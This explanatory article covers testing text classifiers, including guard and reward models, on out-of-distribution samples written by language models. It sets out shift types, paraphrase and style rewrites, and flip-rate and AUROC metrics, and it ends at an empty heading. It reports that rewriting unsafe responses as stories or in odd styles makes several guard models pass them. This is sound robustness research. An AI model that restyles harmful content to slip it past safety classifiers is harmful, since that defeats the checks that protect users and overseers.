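# Testing text classifiers on out-of-distribution samples written by language models

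## What it means for a text to lie outside a classifier's training distribution

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, social networks use them to flag hate speech, and companies use them to sort customer reviews into positive and negative. To train one, developers collect texts, have people label them, and adjust a statistical model until its labels agree with the human ones. The collected texts are a sample from a larger population, such as all the reviews on one film site, and statisticians describe that population with a probability distribution. A text is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a classifier when it comes from a different population. It might come from another site or a later decade, cover a new subject, or be written by a different kind of writer.

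Classifiers in everyday use encounter texts outside their training distribution, and evaluators want to know beforehand how a given classifier will handle them. Finding suitable texts takes time and labelling them takes longer, so evaluators have prompted large language models to write test material, such as paraphrases of existing texts, longer or restyled copies, and passages on unrelated subjects. The generator is the language model that writes the samples, and the classifier under test is the model whose reliability the evaluator wants to measure. Researchers disagree about how much evaluators can learn from such tests.

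### Why a held-out score flatters the classifier

In the standard test, developers set aside a random part of their labelled collection, train the classifier on the rest, and report how often it labels the held-out part correctly. This gives a sound estimate of accuracy on further texts from the same source, but it is misleading when taken as a measure of accuracy in general.

Datasets have gaps that come from how they were collected. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) gives the example of SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where it does follow. This is an accident of how crowd workers wrote the sentences, but a model can raise its score by treating "cat" as evidence that the second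 sentence doesn't follow. Because the data is split randomly into training and test sets, both have the same gap, and the held-out score cannot reveal the shortcut. Gathering more data by the same procedure doesn't help, because the new data will have the gap too.

A classifier can score well on a standard test and still fail on sentences unlike those it was trained on. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained BERT and RoBERTa, two language models commonly used as the base for classifiers, on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The models reached similar accuracy, 92.7% and 94.8%, and scored 91.5% and 93.9% on the sentences in SST-2's validation set that contain a negation. The researchers then generated simple sentences about air travel in which the negation comes last, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."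 BERT failed 84.8% of these and RoBERTa 7.2%.

The form of the negation is more likely to have caused the failures than the change of subject from films to air travel. On plain sentences of praise and complaint about air travel, the same two models failed 0.0% and 0.2% of the time.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Write $x$ for a text and $y$ for its correct label. The distribution of labelled texts then factors into two parts:

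$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The term $p(x)$ gives how often each text turns up. The term $p(y \mid x)$ is the rule that links a text to its label, in other words the task itself. In a covariate shift ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable) the first term differs between training and test data while the second stays put:

$$p_{\text{test}}(x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$$

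Reviews may become longer or chattier, or cover books instead of films, while what counts as praise stays the same. According to the survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), researchers consider this kind of shift most often.

The rule can also change, which the survey calls label shift. Its example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software but a compliment in a review of mascara. An evaluator who moves a classifier from one product to another may intend only a covariate shift but also introduce some label shift. The old labels are then wrong for some of the new texts, and the test will count correct predictions as errors.

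In semantic shift, the text belongs to a category or topic that the classifier was never trained on, so none of its labels is correct. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, give the example of a flight-booking dialogue system that receives a request for meal vouchers. They distinguish this from what they call background shift by dividing a text's features into two groups. Semantic features, such as "best" or "beautifully" in a review, vary with the label, while background features, such as "movie" or "book", are independent of it. Moving from film reviews on IMDB to book reviews on GoodReads changes the background features a great deal but the semantic features hardly at all.

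For most purposes, background shift is the same as covariate shift, but the two do not match exactly. Arora and his co-authors also use "semantic shift" for a set of film reviews that people edited just enough to reverse the verdict. Those reviews are still positive or negative, so there is no new category, but the words that signal the verdict have changed. Arora and his co-authors acknowledge that dividing features cleanly into background and semantic ones is a simplification. If a site's users mostly dislike horror films, for example, the background word "haunted" carries some information about the label. The two shifts often occur together, and the researchers classify each case by the dominant one.

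A classifier can still be accurate on OOD text. In the same paper, a RoBERTa classifier trained on SST-2 kept 92.0% accuracy on full-length IMDB reviews, against 93.8% on SST-2 itself. "Out-of-distribution" describes where a text comes from, so how well the classifier handles it has to be tested.

### One film review and three test texts

Suppose a developer has trained a sentiment classifier on film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as its only labels, and that the held-out set contains this positive review:

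> The first hour drags, but the last twenty minutes are the best work she has ever done, and I left the cinema happy.

An evaluator wants to know how the classifier copes with unfamiliar input and derives three test texts. The first is a paraphrase:

> It takes an hour to find its feet, but she has never made anything better than the final twenty minutes, and I came out smiling.

The correct output is still "positive". This rewrite is label-preserving because the new wording keeps the verdict, so the evaluator can reuse the original label without asking anyone to read the new text. If the classifier outputs "negative", perhaps because "never" and "anything" appeared mostly in complaints in its training data, the evaluator has found an error.

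The second text is three times as long as the original:

> I saw this on a wet Tuesday with perhaps a dozen other people. The first hour drags, and one dinner scene could have been half as long. But the last twenty minutes are the best work she has ever done. The camera barely moves, nobody raises a voice, and it all works. I left the cinema happy and walked home.

The correct output is "positive" here too, but less clearly so. The generator lengthened the review partly by adding a complaint about a dinner scene that the original reviewer never made. With two or three more complaints, a careful reader might call the review mixed. Both rewrites are meant as samples of covariate shift, which assumes that the rewriting did not change $p(y \mid x)$.

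The third text has nothing to do with films:

> Enter your total income from all employers in box 4, then subtract the allowances you listed on page 2.

This sample is off-topic. The sentence neither praises nor condemns anything, so neither label is correct. The classifier will still produce one, because a typical classifier turns its internal scores into probabilities that add up to one across its labels. With two labels, the larger probability is always at least one half, whatever the text. Ideally, the system would decline to label such a text. A simple method, which Arora et al. test, is to withhold the label whenever the top probability falls below a threshold.

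That only works if the probability does fall, and the air-travel experiment gives some reason to doubt that it will. Ribeiro and colleagues included plainly neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian," and counted any probability of "positive" between one third and two thirds as a neutral answer. BERT still failed 94.6% of these sentences and RoBERTa 81.8%. The researchers attributed this to training on only two labels. The evaluator therefore counts correct labels for the two rewrites, but counts how often the system declines to answer for the tax-form text, where accuracy has no meaning.

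It is debatable whether a classifier should be tested on texts unrelated to its task. Arora and his co-authors exclude such inputs because users usually know what a system is for, and a tax form given to a film-review classifier could be excluded for the same reason. A user would not submit a tax form as a review, but a script that collects reviews automatically could pick one up by mistake. This is probably rarer than a long or oddly worded review.

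### Natural shift and generated shift

Covariate and semantic shift describe what changes. The source of the changed text is a separate choice that determines how much control the experimenter has. A natural shift is a difference between texts that people wrote for their own reasons in different places, at different times or in different populations, such as those on IMDB and GoodReads. The experimenter does not control this difference. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* defines a generated shift as one where the experimenter constructs one side of the comparison to have a specific property, by hand, by rule or by machine. The dispute over language models concerns only generated shifts in which a model writes or rewrites the samples on instruction.

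An evaluator who wants to test a classifier on longer film reviews can collect them from a magazine. Those reviews will also have been edited, use a wider vocabulary and perhaps discuss older films, so a fall in accuracy could have any of several causes. Alternatively, the evaluator can have a generator lengthen the reviews already in the test set. If the generator follows its instructions, the subject, film and verdict stay the same, but every sample will also contain the generator's phrasing.

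A human reviewer could have written the paraphrase word for word, and it would then have been an ordinary in-distribution text. Strictly speaking, whether a text is OOD depends on the process that produced it, and it may be impossible to tell from the text alone. A thousand paraphrases from one generator are a different population from a thousand human reviews, even if no single paraphrase looks out of place.

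### What evaluators used before they could prompt a model

Researchers constructed tests for classifiers before they began prompting language models to write them. CheckList, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues, has three types of test: simple labelled examples of one skill, edits that should leave the output unchanged (such as a different city name), and edits that should push it in a known direction. Users write templates with slots, and software fills them in. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) did the same for hate speech with 29 tests and 3,728 short cases, each of which five annotators checked. Perspective, a commercial moderation model from Google Jigsaw, got only 3.8% of the negated statements right, such as those saying that no member of a group deserves to die. Gardner and colleagues had experts make small edits to existing test items, usually to flip the label,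 and called the results contrast sets. BERT's accuracy on IMDb reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2% after the edits, while human accuracy barely changed (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited reviews were not simply harder. A less laborious alternative was to swap words automatically until the classifier changed its answer, as Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) did with TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. They reported that their edits preserved meaning, but Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four word-substitution attacks and concluded that 96% to 99% of the altered texts did not preserve the original meaning.

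Evaluators thus seldom had samples that were both reliably labeled and quick to produce. Most contrast sets took one to three minutes per example to write, or roughly 17 to 50 hours for a thousand examples. Gardner and colleagues doubted that anyone could automate the edits that flip a label, because in most cases this would require a model that can already do the task. A large language model can already do the task for film reviews. In both hand-written and prompted tests, a failure exposes a weakness, but a pass shows only that the classifier lacks that particular weakness.

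### The two positions

Supporters of generated tests argue that real out-of-distribution (OOD) data is scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) note that such data is typically unavailable or hard to collect, and they use a language model to write substitutes for training OOD detectors. A language model can produce this data easily, and evaluators can use the prompt to change one property at a time, so they can trace a failure to its cause.

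Supporters of natural tests argue that synthetic tests, such as perturbations and challenge sets, are useful for diagnosis but do not depict robustness "in the wild". *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) takes this view. By the same reasoning, supporters object that tests on text from a prompted language model measure the model's habits along with the classifier's weaknesses, and that only text from a real new source shows how the classifier will perform once deployed.

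Researchers who test classifiers on text written by language models disagree on four questions. The first is whether the original label is still correct after a review is rewritten. The second is whether a classifier's errors come from the change the evaluator asked for or from the generator's way of writing. The third is whether generated samples are as hard and as varied as what people write. The fourth is whether a score on generated samples predicts the score on natural text. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) described the link between synthetic and natural shift as relatively underexplored.

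## The case for generated tests: rewriting labelled samples

By the time a classifier is ready for use, its developers usually have a held-out set of hundreds or thousands of labelled texts. In the simplest kind of generated test, a generator rewrites each of these texts in other words, in another style or at greater length, and the evaluator compares the classifier's outputs on the original and the rewrite.

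### Why evaluators start from labelled texts

Text from a new source has no labels, so someone has to read and label it, and when one category is rare, finding even a few examples takes a lot of reading. For example, a guard model is a classifier that labels a language model's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. An evaluator may want to know whether it still recognises dangerous instructions when they are written as a story. Stories are easy to collect, but nearly all of them are harmless, so finding fifty unsafe ones could mean reading thousands. A generator can rewrite fifty responses that people have already labelled unsafe as stories within minutes.

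The original labels can be reused only if rewriting a text doesn't change its correct label. In that case, rewriting 100 labelled texts in three styles gives 300 test samples without further labelling.

Rewriting also lets the evaluator change one property at a time, which isn't possible with reviews collected from a magazine. Each original is compared with its own rewrite. If a review is hard to classify because its verdict is mixed, it is hard in both versions, so the comparison is still fair.

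For some classifiers, text from a language model is the normal input. Guard models screen chatbot responses, so the objection that generated samples are unlike human writing matters less for them. Human writing increasingly passes through language models too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 21% of peer reviews at a recent leading AI conference were AI-generated. Some of the rewrites in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, come from everyday requests, such as fixing a claim's grammar, that users make without intending to fool a classifier. Still, a response restyled by a generator on request may differ from anything a chatbot would write unprompted.

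### Choosing, rewriting, filtering and scoring

The evaluator first picks the labelled texts to rewrite, known as seeds. Their labels have to be trustworthy, because any error carries over to every rewrite. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) started from a public dataset of 300 model responses, each labelled as harmful or not by a majority vote of three people. They drew 100 at random, half of them unsafe. Three of the four guard models they tested came out after the dataset, and they acknowledge that developers may have trained on it or on similar data. A guard model that saw the seeds in training will do better on them than on similar texts it hasn't seen, and part of any drop on the rewrites will come from losing that advantage.

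A typical prompt combines an instruction to change one thing with an instruction to leave the rest alone. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, told Llama 3 70B to "Paraphrase the following text while maintaining the style" and added "Make sure the meaning is completely the same without any changes." Eiras and colleagues used a template with a slot for the style, which they filled for stories with "it should sound like a storytelling narrative". The template also required the generator to "include the same keywords and information as the original response". *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) lists twelve rewriting requests, from a bare "Rephrase the following text" to rewriting "in a more formal way without adding or removing content". The bare request is close to a neutral rewrite, which asks for no change of meaning, style or length. Evaluators can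 use it to estimate how much the generator's own phrasing contributes.

Whether a change counts as style depends on what the classifier is for. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* includes a prompt to make the tone more cautious. A film review can become more cautious and still be positive, but for a fact-checker, "the drug cures migraine" and "the drug may relieve migraine" are different claims, and the evidence might refute the first and support the second.

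Evaluators can also vary how heavily the samples are rewritten. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested classifiers that infer an author's native language from a scientific abstract, using three rewriting prompts that ranged from light proofreading to a full improvement of fluency. No model classified abstracts it had rewritten itself. A classifier built on Gemma, Google's open model, classified the rewrites from Alibaba's Qwen, and vice versa. This is a sensible rule for any such test, since a classifier may react unusually to phrasing from the model it is built on.

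Rewritten texts need to be filtered because rewriting can change their meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues found significant changes of meaning even when they had asked only for grammar edits. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) used an LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether two texts mean the same. For some of their transformations, Wu and colleagues converted the original and rewritten texts into numerical vectors and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, with up to ten attempts per text. Eiras and colleagues obtained new human labels. Automatic filters cost little but let some altered texts through.

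Finally the evaluator scores each original together with its rewrite. Of $n$ pairs, let $b$ be the number where the classifier is right on the original and wrong on the rewrite, and $c$ the number where it is wrong on the original and right on the rewrite. The change in the error rate and its approximate standard error are

$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}(\Delta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

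Suppose 500 reviews give $b = 40$ and $c = 10$, and errors rise from 10% to 16%. The standard error of this increase is about 1.4 percentage points. With two unrelated samples of 500 reviews each and the same error rates, it would be about 2.1 points, and the evaluator would need more than twice as many reviews to match the paired result. A test on text from a new source cannot use pairing, because the new texts have no originals.

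### When the style changes

Evaluators were restyling benchmark texts before guard models became a common target. DecodingTrust, an earlier test suite for language models, included style transformations in its out-of-distribution part. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation platform, still used that part, with 9,592 samples, as its only out-of-distribution test.

The experiment in *Know Thy Judge* is smaller but gives better evidence that the labels still applied after rewriting. Eiras and colleagues had Mistral's Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, rewrite each of the 100 responses as bullet points, a news report and a story. They then had human annotators label the new versions without seeing the old ones, whereas researchers in most such studies assume that the labels still apply. Agreement with the original labels was 1.0 for the bullet points, 0.99 for the news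 reports and 1.0 for the stories. Checking 300 rewrites took some of the labour that the method should save, though reading rewrites is quicker than searching for samples.

The story versions had the largest effect. With 50 unsafe and 50 safe responses, each response is worth 0.02 on the published error rates, so the rates convert into counts:

| Guard model | Unsafe responses missed: original | Unsafe responses missed: story | Safe responses flagged: original | Safe responses flagged: story |
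|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

The false negative rate, the share of unsafe responses that a guard model labels safe, rose by 0.24 for the HarmBench classifier, 0.20 for ShieldGemma and 0.10 for WildGuard. Eiras and colleagues write that WildGuard's rate rose by 0.12, but their table shows it rising from 0.02 to 0.12.

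These three guard models missed more dangerous responses but raised fewer false alarms. This suggests that the style shifted their scores towards "safe", so a developer might recover part of the loss by moving the threshold. LLaMA Guard instead flagged more of the safe stories. Overall accuracy would have hidden this difference, because WildGuard and LLaMA Guard each lost two points, WildGuard mainly by missing dangerous responses and LLaMA Guard by flagging harmless ones.

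The other styles had smaller effects. When the responses were rewritten as news reports, the HarmBench classifier missed six more unsafe ones, and no other error count for any guard model changed by more than two. Rewriting them as bullet points raised the accuracy of all four models by one or two points. An evaluator who tested only one new style could therefore have judged the same guard model fragile or sound, depending on the style.

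Eiras and colleagues omit error bars because they ran the guard models at temperature zero, which removes randomness from their output. But the choice of 100 responses is also random, and this matters when only 50 of them are unsafe. The HarmBench result holds up even if rewriting the responses as stories corrected all six original misses and produced 18 new ones, since a two-sided sign test would still give a p-value of about 0.02. WildGuard's result is weaker, with a p-value of about 0.06 even in the best case of five new misses and no corrections. The experiment is therefore good evidence that style alone can make a guard model miss unsafe responses, though it is a poor basis for ranking the four models.

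### When only the wording changes

A paraphrase is a milder change, so one would expect fewer errors. Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models on paraphrases of responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language. One small model, Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion parameters, wrote the responses, paraphrased them and filtered the paraphrases. Each guard model scored every text for safety between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as safe.

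Pinneri and Louizos measure the label flip rate, which is the share of originals for which at least one paraphrase reverses a guard model's decision. This requires no human labels, because it compares the model's decision on a paraphrase with its own decision on the original. In one of their examples, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, and the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41. Both decline to answer, so at least one of the two decisions is wrong.

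The label flip rate measures consistency, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. If a guard model wrongly flags a harmless response and then passes its paraphrase, the flip is a correction. The rate also depends on the number of paraphrases. If each one reverses the decision with probability $q$, independently of the others, then $k$ paraphrases give a rate of

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.1$, the flip rate is 10% with one paraphrase per original and 65% with ten, so flip rates from studies that use different numbers of paraphrases are not comparable.

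Pinneri and Louizos group the rates by the original's score. Among originals that scored 0.25 or below, which they call confidently unsafe, 35.71% to 75.00% flipped, depending on the guard model. Among the ambiguous originals, which scored between 0.25 and 0.75, 23.55% to 83.33% flipped. Among the confidently safe originals, which scored 0.75 or above, 0.06% to 0.80% flipped.

They do not give the number of originals in each bin, but the safe bin must be large, because a rate of 0.06% is possible only with more than 1,500 originals. The other bins could be tiny. The 50.00% and 75.00% for the two LLaMA Guard models in the unsafe bin would fit two and four originals, and the 83.33% in the ambiguous bin would fit six. A separate table, split at a score of 0.5, gives a better lower limit. In that table, 59.09% of the originals that LLaMA Guard 8B scored unsafe flipped, which requires at least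 22 originals (13 of 22). The true number may be larger, but a few dozen texts would explain the round percentages.

The 44.53% average flip rate for LLaMA Guard 8B is the plain mean of its three bins, so a bin of perhaps a few dozen texts counts as much as one with many hundreds. Of the originals that this guard model scored safe, 0.54% flipped. High flip rates among the few it scored unsafe are also partly to be expected. If most responses in a collection are harmless, an unusually low safety score is often a fluke of phrasing, and a paraphrase will tend to raise it. The unsafe bin still deserves attention, and needs more texts with human labels, because passing a dangerous response after rewording is the most serious error a guard model can make.

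Pinneri and Louizos also used two small sets of paraphrases written and checked by people, one of refusals and one of agreements. LLaMA Guard 8B gave every refusal a high average score, but for particular prompts, rewording moved the score by almost the whole scale. The score for "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" differed from the reference refusal's score by up to 0.99. These are worst cases over many prompts, but they show that the instability also occurs when people write the paraphrases.

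The same researchers then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. Using the average score of the set as the target pushed the models towards labelling everything safe, which makes flips rare but the guard model useless. With a more cautious target, flips on ordinary paraphrases became rarer on average, and accuracy on a separate human-labelled benchmark rose for five of the six models, for example from 72.49% to 74.54% for LLaMA Guard 8B.

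To see whether the gains carried over, Pinneri and Louizos wrote a further test in styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. These are the flip rates for confidently safe originals, in percent:

| Guard model | Ordinary paraphrases, before training | Unseen styles, before training | Unseen styles, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 0.25 | 6.47 | 10.04 |
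| LLaMA Guard 1B | 0.80 | 13.26 | 17.04 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.06 | 18.90 | 26.85 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.77 | 49.44 | 30.29 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58 | 9.69 | 3.97 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49 | 11.52 | 10.18 |

Before training, a strong change of style caused far more flips than a paraphrase in every guard model. Pinneri and Louizos summarise the effect of training as significantly lower flip rates on the unseen styles. All six rates fell for the confidently unsafe originals, but three of the six rose for the confidently safe ones. Each bin is based on the trained model's own scores, so the rates before and after training do not cover exactly the same texts. Even so, the summary leaves out the increases, which mean more false alarms on harmless text in styles such as pirate talk.

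Wu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by testing rankings. Their subjects are reward models, which score a language model's responses and help to train it. Each item consists of a prompt, a better response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, and the reward model $R$ is right if it scores the better response higher. After a transformation that turns $(x, y_w, y_l)$ into $(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_w, \tilde{y}_l)$, the order should be the same:

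$$R(x,y_w) > R(x,y_l) \iff R(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}_w) > R(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}_l)$$

If the rewriting makes both responses a little worse, their order should survive, so a reward model gets no penalty for noticing the damage.

Only one of the 28 transformations in *reWordBench*, the paraphrase, comes from a prompted language model. Two others use different neural networks, one to translate the text into Spanish and back, and the other to turn it into speech and transcribe it. The remaining 25 follow rules or templates, such as swapping neighbouring letters, putting the text in quotation marks or renaming the variables in a program. The benchmark's overall results are therefore not evidence about text written by language models.

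Paraphrasing alone lowers accuracy considerably. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the ten reward models, fell from 0.91 to 0.75, and InternLM2-20B from 0.88 to 0.80. Back-translation and converting the text to speech and back lowered the Skywork model's accuracy by about as much as paraphrasing (0.15 and 0.14), which makes it less likely that some quirk of Llama's prose was responsible. Removing one random word lowered it by only 0.02. Rule-based transformations designed to mislead can have a much larger effect. Appending the wrong program after the right one, where it has no effect, lowered the same model's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.15. The most accurate of the seven classifier-type reward models lost its top rank under 18 of the 28 transformations.

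The best evidence that paraphrases reveal a real weakness is that training a reward model on them also made it more robust to other transformations. Wu and colleagues trained the model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. On ordinary chat items, its accuracy loss under paraphrasing fell from 5.0 to 1.4 percentage points. Its loss under the other transformations, none of which it had seen in training, fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. There would be little reason to expect this second improvement if the paraphrase failures were artefacts of one generator. However, accuracy on unaltered chat items dropped from 93.6% to 90.5%.

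### When the text becomes longer

Length is a natural property to test. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality, because people often preferred the longer response in the training data. Length can also cause mechanical failures. For example, Wu and colleagues cut the input to their own reward models at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), so anything decisive after that point is lost.

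But length is hard to change by itself. If a generator is told to triple the length of a film review, any new material it adds, such as the complaint about a dinner scene in the earlier example, can shift the verdict. Saying everything twice keeps the verdict but produces a text that no reviewer would write, and wordier phrasing makes the tone more formal or more hesitant. Srivastava and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to write a text that differs from another in exactly one attribute, so they use a language model to approximate one. They illustrate the problem with a response whose length changes along with its clarity.

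Rewriting can also change a text's length when nobody asked for it. In *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, the models shortened the texts by about 5% to 37% on average in every collection but one, where they lengthened them by about 40%. They also used longer words and shorter sentences and made the tone more negative. The restyling in *Know Thy Judge* has the same problem. In the one example that Eiras and colleagues print, the story version is roughly three times as long as the original. Some of the errors on the stories may therefore come from the added length, or from the harmful content being spread more thinly.

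Prompts can limit the problem. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) used machine-written text to test a detector, and its rewriting prompt included an instruction to keep the length similar to the original. For longer text, it used "Expand but not extend the paragraph in a persuasive style." That instruction is unclear, and it also asks for a change of style.

A rule-based rewrite can keep a sample's meaning exactly. One transformation in *reWordBench* appends an empty phrase such as "and true is true" five times to the prompt and to both responses. Accuracy fell by 0.00 to 0.07 for nine of the ten reward models and rose from 0.71 to 0.83 for the tenth. Because both responses receive padding of about the same length, a preference for longer text largely cancels out. The test therefore mainly measures whether pointless words change which response the model scores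 higher, and it provides little evidence about how the model would score a long-winded but sensible response.

Another approach controls for length by selecting texts rather than rewriting them. Wu and colleagues compared the output of two systems, then repeated the comparison using only pairs of responses that differed in length by at most three tokens, to check that length did not explain the result. This left between 100 and 250 of roughly 3,000 pairs. To train a reward model, Srivastava and colleagues pair two responses with an unrelated question, so that neither answers it, and teach the model to treat them as tied. An evaluator could use such pairs to test for length bias, because quality cannot explain why a reward model would consistently prefer the longer of two irrelevant responses.

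For a sentiment classifier or a guard model, the most informative design is probably to have the generator rewrite each sample at its original length, at double and at triple, with the same instruction each time not to add facts or opinions. The same-length versions show how many errors come from rewriting alone. A further rise in errors at double and triple length suggests that the cause is length or something the generator added. Human checks should concentrate on the triple-length versions, because the generator is most likely to invent content when it has the most space to fill.

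## The case for generated tests: off-topic samples and unfamiliar categories

An off-topic text, such as a tax form given to a film-review classifier, has no correct label. The evaluator therefore measures whether the classifier declines to label it, or whether a separate out-of-distribution detector, a program that scores how unfamiliar a text is, flags it first.

Guard models are an exception, because every text is either "safe" or "unsafe". For example, a harmless recipe is still safe when it is written in a language the guard model wasn't trained on, and a form of deception its developers never thought of is still unsafe. The evaluator can therefore count ordinary errors on both, and a detector that flags everything unfamiliar will misclassify the recipe.

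Off-topic samples are in one way easier to generate than rewrites, because they only have to fall outside the classifier's subjects. Almost any text on a distant subject will work, but texts that fall just outside the classifier's subjects are much harder to write.

### Two ways to score a detector

A detector gives each text a score $S(x)$, and the system accepts the text as familiar if the score reaches a threshold. The simplest detector uses the classifier's highest class probability as the score.

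Researchers usually report two numbers. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random in-distribution text scores higher than a random OOD text, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{in}}) > S(x_{\text{out}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(S(x_{\text{in}}) = S(x_{\text{out}})\big)$$

A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The other metric, FPR95, is the false positive rate at 95% recall. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution texts, then reports the share of OOD texts it also accepts.

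Suppose an evaluator has twenty film reviews and five off-topic texts. Fifteen reviews score 0.95, four score 0.75 and one scores 0.58. The off-topic texts score 0.52, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.85. A threshold of 0.75 accepts 19 of the 20 reviews (95%) and also the off-topic text at 0.85, so FPR95 is 20%. The review scores higher in 93 of the 100 possible pairs of a review and an off-topic text. AUROC is therefore high, at 0.93, even though the threshold accepts one off-topic text in five.

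Studies of guard models often report the same trade-off the other way round. They fix the false alarm rate (the share of ordinary safe texts wrongly flagged), often at 1%, and report recall (the share of bad texts caught). The detector in the example has a recall of 80% at a false alarm rate of 5%.

### Distant and near samples

Abbas and colleagues call OOD texts far when they come from a different domain than the training data, and near when they come from the same domain but belong to different classes. For example, an intent classifier for a banking assistant sorts requests into the actions the assistant supports. A question about who painted the Sistine Chapel is far. "Can I leave my savings account to my niece?" is near, because it concerns banking but asks for something the assistant may not offer. "How do I keep my balance on a steep river bank?" is near in another sense, because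 it shares the words "balance" and "bank" with real banking requests.

Before language models could write such questions on demand, researchers built near samples numerically. *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (2021) mixed the internal features of texts from different known classes to get "hard" outliers. These outliers can help train a detector, but they are points in a feature space, so nobody can read one to check whether a user might say it.

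Near samples are more informative than far ones because users' unsupported requests tend to be close to supported ones. Good detectors also catch nearly all far samples, so those samples do little to distinguish one good detector from another.

Abbas and colleagues trained detectors on generated text and tested them on published OOD datasets, which also checks whether the generated text resembles real OOD text. For far samples, they first asked Llama 3 70B for a few texts, such as maths questions, and then used those as examples to generate more. For near samples, they showed the model texts from the classifier's own domain and asked for a different kind of text, such as film reviews based on news comments. They filtered out invalid, repetitive and unsuitably long or short results, then trained a classifier with a third label for OOD text in addition to its usual two.

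The table gives FPR95 in percent for eight of their nine dataset pairs, so lower is better:

| In-distribution texts | OOD texts | Top-probability threshold | Trained on generated OOD text | Trained on the real OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | Maths problems (far) | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| News comments | Programming problems (far) | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| News comments | Film reviews (near) | 92.31 | 10.16 | 0.055 |
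| News comments | Statements about minorities (near) | 92.77 | 12.66 | 4.79 |
| Chatbot exchanges, unethical behaviour | Maths problems (far) | 91.35 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Chatbot exchanges, unethical behaviour | Programming problems (far) | 98.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chatbot exchanges, unethical behaviour | Sexual content, drugs and weapons (near) | 89.71 | 55.78 | 22.00 |
| Chatbot exchanges, unethical behaviour | Discrimination and hate speech (near) | 93.36 | 66.38 | 50.56 |

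The ninth pair tests whether a reward model can distinguish chat from reasoning tasks. Training on generated text gave 94.8% accuracy, while training on real data gave 95.2%.

Thresholding the top probability barely works on any pair. Training on generated text works as well as training on real data for the far pairs but clearly worse for the near ones. In the last row, even training on real data leaves half of the OOD texts undetected, probably because the categories overlap (a chatbot exchange can be both unethical and hateful). For the pair with sexual content, drugs and weapons, the classifier with the third label also had lower accuracy on the original task, 68.91% compared with 83.54% without it.

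One reason to discount these results somewhat is that the prompts describe the data used in the test. The prompt for maths problems even specified that the final answer should come after "####", as it does in GSM8K, the maths dataset used in the test. A developer who doesn't know what users will send cannot write such a precise prompt. Still, a detector trained on generated maths problems and generated statements about minorities also reached an FPR95 of zero on programming problems, which it had not seen in training, so what it learned was not limited to the kinds of text in the prompts.

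The other problem is that the classifier's labels, toxic and non-toxic, do apply to the statements about minorities, which come from ToxiGen. Of 145 statements that the detector failed to flag as OOD, the classifier labelled 111 correctly, and a user would hardly mind the detector missing those. ToxiGen is also machine-generated, so this pair cannot show that generated text is a good substitute for human writing.

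### What people write when asked for out-of-scope requests

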